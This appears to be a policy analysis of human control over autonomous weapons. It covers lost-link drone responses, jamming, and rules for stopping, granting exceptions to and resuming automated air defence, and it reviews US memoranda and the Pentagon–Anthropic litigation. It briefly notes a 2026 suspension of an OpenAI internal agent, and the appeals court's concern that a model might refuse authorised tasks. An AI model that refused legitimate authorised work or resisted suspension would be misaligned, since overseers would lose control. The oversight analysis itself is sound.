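Experts disagree on how autonomous the drone was. Bondar calls its targeting fully autonomous, while McAuliffe calls it "partial autonomy" because people picked the general area. If the operators chose that petrol station as the target, the software may only have chosen the point of impact, much as a missile might steer for a ship's engine room. If they gave the drone an area and a type of object, the software chose the target. Investigators with a copy of the software could find out which happened by running it on video of similar tanks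 somewhere else. If it selected those tanks for attack too, it was choosing targets by category.

The strike is evidence of what operators lose without a link to the drone, since a pilot with one might have steered round the building or turned back. At 25 metres per second, a flight of 14 kilometres takes more than nine minutes, and a driver can arrive, fill up and leave in five, so the operators could not have known at launch who would be there when the drone arrived. The deaths do not show that software picks worse targets than people do, because the drone missed the tanks and people had sent it to a petrol station in a city. None of the accounts reports that the station had any military use.

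### What a drone can do when its link fails

Designers have six main options for a lost link.

| Response | Human control that remains | Main risks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Return | People set the route and can decide again once the drone is back | It leads the enemy to the launch site; it may get lost if the enemy also jams satellite navigation |
| Loiter | People set the place and the time limit, and can resume command if the link recovers | The battery runs down while an armed drone circles within the enemy's reach |
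| Land | People chose the landing area, if the planners set one | Civilians find a live warhead, or the enemy captures the drone |
| Self-destruct | People chose the conditions and perhaps the place | Fragments hit people below; a short dropout destroys a working drone |
| Continue to the chosen target | The pilot's choice of target still holds | Nobody can react if civilians approach, and the tracker may switch to another object |
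| Seek a new target | Only the target category, area and duration set before launch | The software mistakes a civilian object for a military one, and nobody looks at it first |

The best response to a lost link changes during the flight. A drone in transit with a disarmed warhead can turn back along its route until it has left the jammed area. If the link fails over the search area before anyone has marked a target, the drone should keep its warhead disarmed and leave. Once a pilot has marked a tank and the drone is 50 metres away, breaking off may be more dangerous than continuing, because the drone would carry an armed warhead to a place nobody has examined. The American rule of 2012, since superseded, drew its line between the last two rows of the table.

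The drone's software must also distinguish a lost link from a brief interruption. If it waits five seconds for the signal to recover, the drone covers 125 metres. That distance is harmless in transit but uses up a quarter of a 500-metre attack run, so a force needs a separate waiting time for each phase of flight.

Civil rules for remotely piloted aircraft are simpler. The EU's 2019 regulation on drone design requires several classes of drone to have a reliable and predictable way to recover a lost link or, failing that, to end the flight with less danger to others in the air and on the ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration's handbook for air traffic controllers lists a radar code, 7400, that an uncrewed aircraft may transmit when it loses its link. Operators program the lost-link procedure beforehand, so controllers can find out where the aircraft will go.

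Military forces should copy the predictability of civil lost-link procedures. A force should tell its own air-defence crews, though not the enemy, which routes its drones will take home, because the crews might otherwise mistake a returning drone that is out of contact for an attack. The rest of the civil approach suits military drones less well, because it assumes that links are lost by accident and that ending a flight early does little harm. An enemy may jam the link specifically to end the flight.

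### The argument from jamming

If a force orders every drone to break off when its link fails, the enemy can protect a column of tanks by switching on a jammer, without shooting anything down. The more strictly the force follows this rule, the more useful jamming becomes to the enemy. An enemy without such a rule keeps hitting targets even when its own links are jammed. Jamming is also cheap. War on the Rocks reports that devices that disrupt satellite navigation cost a few dozen dollars, and quotes Horowitz on the "necessity" of AI-enabled weapons where an enemy can easily disrupt remote control.

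A drone that transmits nothing is also harder to detect and doesn't reveal where its operator is. The adviser quoted by Levytska warned people in Zaporizhzhia that a drone detector no longer protected them. These advantages give a force reason to leave out the link, as Russia seems to have done. A rule that applies only when a link is lost would never apply to such a drone. Control requirements therefore also have to cover weapons launched without a link, or a force could avoid the requirements by removing the radio.

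Jamming is a convincing reason to let a drone finish the last part of its flight without a pilot. But the CSIS accuracy figures describe drones that navigate by themselves, usually to a target a person has already chosen. A force can keep most of the gain in accuracy under a rule that lets a drone continue to the tank its pilot marked but forbids it to choose another. Jamming that starts after the pilot has marked the tank would then no longer save it. To justify letting drones choose new targets, the force would need to know how many additional hits that would bring, and the CSIS figures don't show this.

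Autonomous drones can also still be shot down. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026) reports that Ukrainian crews used interceptor drones to shoot down the AI version of the Molniya over Zaporizhzhia in July. In March, the same interceptors accounted for 43 percent of the Molniyas that Ukraine brought down. A force that limits its drones' autonomy therefore still has ways to protect itself against an enemy that does not.

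The case for letting a drone select its own targets is stronger far behind the front. Modern Ghana reports that nine of 13 published videos of Hornet strikes came from more than 80 kilometres behind it. A drone may have no link to its operator for most of such a flight, and a convoy will have moved since launch. If the drone is allowed to attack only what a person has marked, it may be unable to attack the convoy. Planners can choose a bridge or an ammunition depot before launch, so jamming is no reason to let software choose those targets.

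### Limits set before launch

Supporters of autonomy can argue that people still control a drone after it loses contact, because they set its limits before launch. How much control those limits provide depends on what can change between launch and impact.

Very little changes during a 20-second attack on a tank in open country. A person on foot covers about 28 metres in that time, and the pilot has just seen the surroundings. The pilot's last look, a short time limit and a rule against switching targets preserve most of the control that matters. In a town, 20 seconds is less safe because a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 280 metres and can reach the target from outside the camera's view. A force could allow lock-on in towns only within 100 metres, which leaves 4 seconds without contact, and forbid attacks there when it expects jamming at longer range.

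The limits become much weaker during a long search, because the software has to classify everything the drone passes. Suppose it mistakes one civilian lorry in 100 for a military one. If the drone passes 200 civilian lorries in two hours and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one mistake is 87 percent. If the drone may attack only tanks, and the software mistakes one civilian lorry in 10,000 for a tank, the chance falls to 2 percent. These error rates are invented, but they illustrate why a narrow target type protects civilians better than a time limit alone. The drone that follows a marked tank doesn't have to classify the lorries.

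A drone that correctly identifies a tank could still kill refugees who gather around it after launch, because headquarters cannot call off a drone it cannot reach. In a search that lasts hours, limits set before launch can replace supervision only where civilians are very unlikely to appear, such as a stretch of open sea or a defensive line that both sides have cleared of people. It is not enough that a road behind the front was empty in the morning, because civilians may use it later in the day.

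Instead of abandoning long searches, a force can let the drone look for a target without a link but have it fly to a point where it can reconnect, or send a picture through a relay, before it attacks. If the drone gets no answer within a set time, it leaves. A person can then check the target one last time, but the transmission may reveal the drone, and a convoy may drive away in the meantime. The enemy can also jam the relay. Where the force can't reconnect at all, it has to accept that some convoys will escape, or show that an unsupervised search meets the conditions above.

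### Restraint that each side can check

If both sides gave up drones that choose new targets, neither would gain an advantage from them, but each would need to know that the other had complied. Hindustan Times points out that a permitted drone and a forbidden one may have the same airframe, camera and computer. Evidence of the difference is likely to come only from wreckage after a strike. An army could also convert a permitted drone into a forbidden one with a software update soon after an inspection.

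Even wreckage may not help investigators. According to Euromaidan Press, the AI version of the Molniya has a separate circuit that sets off an explosion when someone opens the top cover. The Zaporizhzhia investigators got their findings because some drones survived with unencrypted computers, and a manufacturer can easily add encryption.

Controls on parts do little to help either. Neither of the two main multilateral export control regimes, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. Nvidia says it doesn't sell the Jetson Orin in Russia, but resellers do, and the company cannot trace their sales.

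The lack of verification weakens the case for a mutual ban, but a force must spare civilians whether or not its enemy does. In short attacks on marked military objects, a force can unilaterally forbid its weapons to select new targets after contact is lost, and lose little. It loses more by doing this in long searches, and an unverified promise from the enemy is a poor reason to accept that loss. The restriction has to be justified by the force's inability to keep the search within the law, which its commanders can judge without knowing anything about the enemy's software.

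## Who may suspend, grant exceptions and resume use

A drone that has lost contact can only follow limits set before launch, but several people could stop most systems during use. A force must decide in advance which of these people may suspend use, who may allow it to continue when a control requirement is not met, and who may restart it. The allocation proposed here is based on what each person can know and do in time. It does not summarise any force's current rules.

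### Matching powers to knowledge

The table applies the argument to the hypothetical airfield battery. The programme authority is the office that manages the weapon's design, testing and upgrades. The times are rough guesses.

| Who | What they know best | How soon they can act | Suitable power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator | What is on the screen, and whether a command worked | Seconds | Stop the battery, or any single engagement |
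| Battery commander | The crew, the repair and the prepared fallback modes | About a minute | Stop; choose a fallback; lift a mistaken stop |
| Air base commander | Friendly aircraft, shelters and neighbouring batteries | Minutes | Stop several units; grant exceptions; resume use after a fault |
| Legal adviser | What the law requires of each option | Minutes if on duty, otherwise hours | Advise before anyone grants an exception |
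| Programme authority | The design, the test results and faults at other units | Hours to weeks | Withdraw a software version; certify a repair |

The operator is usually the first to see that a command has had no effect, and has at most 55 seconds to deal with a slow drone. An operator who must ask permission to stop will often get the answer too late. Resuming use requires information that the operator lacks, such as why the command failed and whether other batteries have the same fault. The decision to resume is also usually less urgent, because a system in a safe stopped state can stay there until the decision is made.

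Either the operator or the battery commander should be able to stop the battery alone, but resuming use should require two people to agree. Suppose the operator and the commander each notice a real fault 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. If either may stop the battery, they will stop it for 96 percent of faults, but if both must agree, for only 64 percent. Suppose each would also wrongly accept a bad repair 20 percent of the time, again independently. One person deciding alone would let through one bad repair in five, while two who must agree would let through one in 25. As with a second reviewer of targets, the second person should judge the repair on different evidence, such as the programme authority's test results.

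Exceptions belong higher up for a different reason. Whoever grants one accepts a risk on other people's behalf. The battery commander is responsible for the people in the barracks but not for the crews of friendly aircraft, who belong to other units. The base commander is responsible for both, and is therefore better placed to decide how much danger the aircrews should bear to protect the barracks.

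### The case against easy stopping

Wrongly stopping an air-defence battery can also kill people. Suppose the battery has three watches a day and an operator wrongly stops it in one watch out of 100, or about 11 times a year. A group of six drones attacks once a day at a random time and kills 1.2 people on average if the battery does not fire. If each wrong stop lasts ten minutes, the expected number of deaths from wrong stops is about 0.09 a year. If only a distant headquarters may lift a stop and takes a day to do it, that number rises to about 13. In this example, slow resumption is far more dangerous than the operator's freedom to stop.

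The objection is stronger if wrong stops happen mostly during raids, when contacts are most confusing. If all 11 happen during raids, even ten-minute stops would lead to about 13 deaths a year, because slow drones get past the battery within 70 seconds of detection. An enemy could also provoke stops, for instance by imitating a friendly aircraft's signals.

The force can reduce this loss by having the battery switch to individual approval when the operator ends automatic fire, provided that mode still meets its requirements. The battery would then lock its launchers only if no remaining mode meets its requirements. Individual approval would cut the loss in a six-drone raid from 1.2 lives to 0.4. The battery commander can also lift a mistaken stop, without an exception, as soon as the crew confirms that every requirement is met.

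Some defences, such as a ship's gun against fast missiles, have no workable slower mode. For these, a force could reasonably require an operator to get a second person's agreement before shutting down the whole defence, while leaving the operator free to abort a single engagement. There is little reason to require such agreement before stopping a planned strike, because a wrong stop usually only delays it.

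### What an exception should record

Suppose the battery's stop command has failed. Individual approval still works, but one operator can approve launches against only four slow drones at once, and the base expects six that night. The base commander decides to allow some automatic fire. The record could look like this:

| Entry | What the airfield's record states |
| --- | --- |
| Unmet requirement | The stop command had no effect in 3 of 10 checks |
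| Reason | A raid of six drones is likely; the second operator is ill and the neighbouring battery is under repair |
| Limits | Automatic fire in the eastern sector only, which air traffic control has closed; it ends if anyone reports a friendly aircraft missing |
| Expiry | 04:00, or the end of the first raid if that comes sooner |
| Responsible person | The base commander, by name, with the time of signature |

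The recorded reason for an exception should include the alternatives the commander considered and rejected. Without them, a reviewer cannot tell whether the exception was necessary or merely convenient. "Operational need" is too vague because it would fit almost any exception.

Nobody can fill in this form after the drones appear, so the base commander has to sign it in the evening and state the event that activates it, such as five or more hostile contacts at once. The battery commander can then apply it within seconds. Signing early also gives the legal adviser hours to examine the plan, mainly to check that it is lawful, because no exception can authorise an attack that the law of armed conflict forbids.

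Renewals need a separate rule, because 28 consecutive six-hour exceptions last a week, and by then the crew will treat automatic fire without a stop command as normal. A force could send the second renewal to the next level of command and the third to the programme authority, which would then have to explain why it has not repaired the fault.

### What must be shown before use resumes

Automatic fire should resume only after engineers have found the cause and tested the repair, and every crew knows what changed. The battery should then return to full use in stages.

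Finding the cause matters most for faults that come and go. Suppose the stop command fails once in 20 attempts and then works 50 times in a row. If the true failure rate is still 5 percent, a run of 50 successes would happen about 8 percent of the time, so it is weak evidence that the fault has gone. But if engineers find that a software update made the stop command wait behind video traffic, they can restore the previous version and test the command under heavy traffic.

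The crew can disconnect one launcher for these tests and keep the others under individual approval. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1 percent requires 300 trials without a failure, which take 100 minutes at 20 seconds each. Someone other than the engineer who made the repair should run the trials.

The briefing has to reach the crews who were asleep when the fault occurred, as well as the crew on watch. Each crew should practise the stop command once on the repaired version. The return can then proceed in three steps:

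1. The software makes automatic decisions, but the launchers obey only the operator. The crew compares the two for a day.
2. The battery may fire automatically in one closed sector, for up to 30 minutes at a time, over the next week.
3. Automatic fire is available wherever the original approval allowed it.

If a check fails at any step, the battery returns to individual approval. Automatic fire can resume only if the programme authority certifies the repair and the base commander decides to resume. If the previous software version is already certified, the base can go back to it instead of waiting weeks for a new certificate. A commander who needs automatic fire before these conditions are met has to grant an exception. Without that requirement, the system could return to use on an order alone, as the Patriot launchers did in April 2003.

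In 2026, OpenAI suspended an internal AI agent built for long-running work and later restored it with restrictions. This is a civilian example of a limited return to use, but the comparison with military systems is imperfect because a company can usually keep such an agent off until it is repaired.

### Discontinuation and waivers in American civil guidance

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB), is a civil rule that links minimum safeguards for AI to rules for stopping its use and granting exceptions. The safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. Agencies must test such AI before use, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators and provide suitable human oversight. Where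 practicable, they must also give it a fail-safe.

If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must "safely discontinue use of the AI functionality". The duty covers only the AI function, so the agency may keep the rest of the system running and have its staff do the AI's part of the work. A similar rule for the battery would require switching off the software that classifies contacts but allow the radar and launchers to stay in use. That amounts to reduced autonomy, but the minimum practices do not include a check that the staff can handle the extra work.

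An agency's chief AI officer may waive a minimum practice and may not delegate that power. The officer must determine in writing, based on a risk assessment of the specific system and context, that following the practice would increase overall risks to safety or rights or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer reports the waiver to OMB within 30 days, certifies each year that it is still valid, and can revoke it at any time. The agency must also publish a summary where law and policy allow. Vought sets no expiry date, but the yearly certification at least requires a regular review, which Directive 3000.09 does not require for its waiver. A weapon in combat would need review much more often than once a year.

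M-25-21 does not apply to the battery, because it excludes AI that is a component of a national security system. Federal law puts equipment integral to a weapon in that category. The memorandum does cover military departments for other purposes, so it could apply to a face-recognition gate at the airfield, unless the gate is itself part of a national security system. It presumes that AI used to control access to government facilities is high-impact.

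M-25-21 still appeared to be in force in June 2026, when NSPM-11, the White House memorandum on AI in national security, cited it as an example of civil AI governance. NSPM-11 ordered a new policy for national security systems within 90 days and required it to be consistent with such civil requirements "to the extent appropriate". That policy could make the duty to discontinue apply to military AI, but the quoted phrase also allows its drafters to leave the duty out. It is unclear whether they met the September deadline. An official who wants to rely on either document should first check its current status.

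### Making refusals harder

Under M-25-21, an official who wants to do without a safeguard must justify it in writing. According to ExecutiveGov, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 instead requires anyone who rejects a request to sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. Commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. Each approval hurdle gets an owner, a deadline and a route for escalation. If an approval authority has not responded after 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office.

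The corrected copy of Hegseth's counter-drone guidance, dated 5 November, tells officials to record each delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). The corrections Vincent describes concern which lawyers handle legal reviews.

Delay has drawbacks, and an approval process that ignores them will be too cautious. Making someone responsible for each hurdle should also help, because a request can otherwise sit for months. But ExecutiveGov's summary doesn't mention a signed explanation for approvals. A reviewer who doubts that anyone has tested a stop command over a new radio link may find it easier to approve the system than to defend a refusal. The Pentagon could correct this by requiring signatures from both those who approve and those who refuse, with approvers naming the tests that justify their decision.

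The memo covers approvals to buy, connect and field equipment and does not change the rules on operational use, so a commander cannot cite it to demand a signed reason before an operator stops a weapon. A unit could still start demanding one. If every stop were recorded under "risk of inaction", operators would soon hesitate. They should have to explain a stop only afterwards, to someone who also reviews cases where a weapon should have been stopped but wasn't.

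### Whether a supplier may set conditions

The company that built a system often knows more about how it fails than the unit that uses it. A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, tested how far a supplier may use that knowledge to set conditions on the system's use.

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for military users prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance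 that AI makes possible.

The same court's earlier *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* summarised the Pentagon's position as being that the Pentagon, not a private company, must decide what its AI tools can safely do. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it did not want to use AI for autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides therefore disagreed at least as much about who sets the limit as about what the limit should be. The Pentagon can revise its own policy alone, but it needs the other side's agreement to change a limit in a contract.

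Under Secretary Emil Michael alleged that Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon in December 2025 that it would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage policies. Requiring such a call would be unworkable for any system that leaves its operator 55 seconds. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing its terms. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model after delivery.

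On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally designated it in March under two separate laws, and two courts reached opposite results:

| Court and date | Law | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Federal district court in California, 27 August 2026 | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Designation unlawful |
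| Federal appeals court in Washington, 25 September 2026 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

The California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism and had denied it due process. The law in question concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a system, and the court found no such risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court also noted that the Pentagon's record did not describe what less intrusive measures the Pentagon had considered, and an exception that does not name the rejected alternatives has the same defect.

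ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the appeals court majority's view that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude, before delivery, to refuse tasks that the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but thought the law depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

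Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). It argues that the majority turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could apply to every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had apparently not decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the appeals ruling does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

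Neither ruling gives a supplier the right to impose conditions that the Pentagon rejects. Even the California court, which ruled only on the penalties, accepted that the Pentagon may choose another vendor.

NSPM-11 also requires agencies, as far as the law permits, to end contracts, including subcontracts, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Agencies may grant exceptions for up to a year, subject to appropriate risk mitigation, and the agency head must report each exception in writing to two presidential assistants within 30 days. Crowell & Moring reads the termination requirement as aimed at companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

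The provision may be narrower, because the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes it as a ban on disabling, degrading or modifying a system "without prior approval". On that reading, a company could keep a restriction that the government had knowingly accepted. But the Pentagon is unlikely to accept one, because Hegseth ordered in January 2026 that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

A force can use a supplier's knowledge without giving the supplier a veto during operations. The contract for the battery's software could require the supplier to list the drone speeds, radar ranges and weather conditions covered by its tests, and to report any new fault within a day of discovering it. The programme authority would then decide whether to withdraw the affected version, and a commander who wanted to use the software outside the listed conditions would need an exception. A supplier that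 considers its product unfit for a task can decline to sell it for that task, preferably before a crew depends on it.
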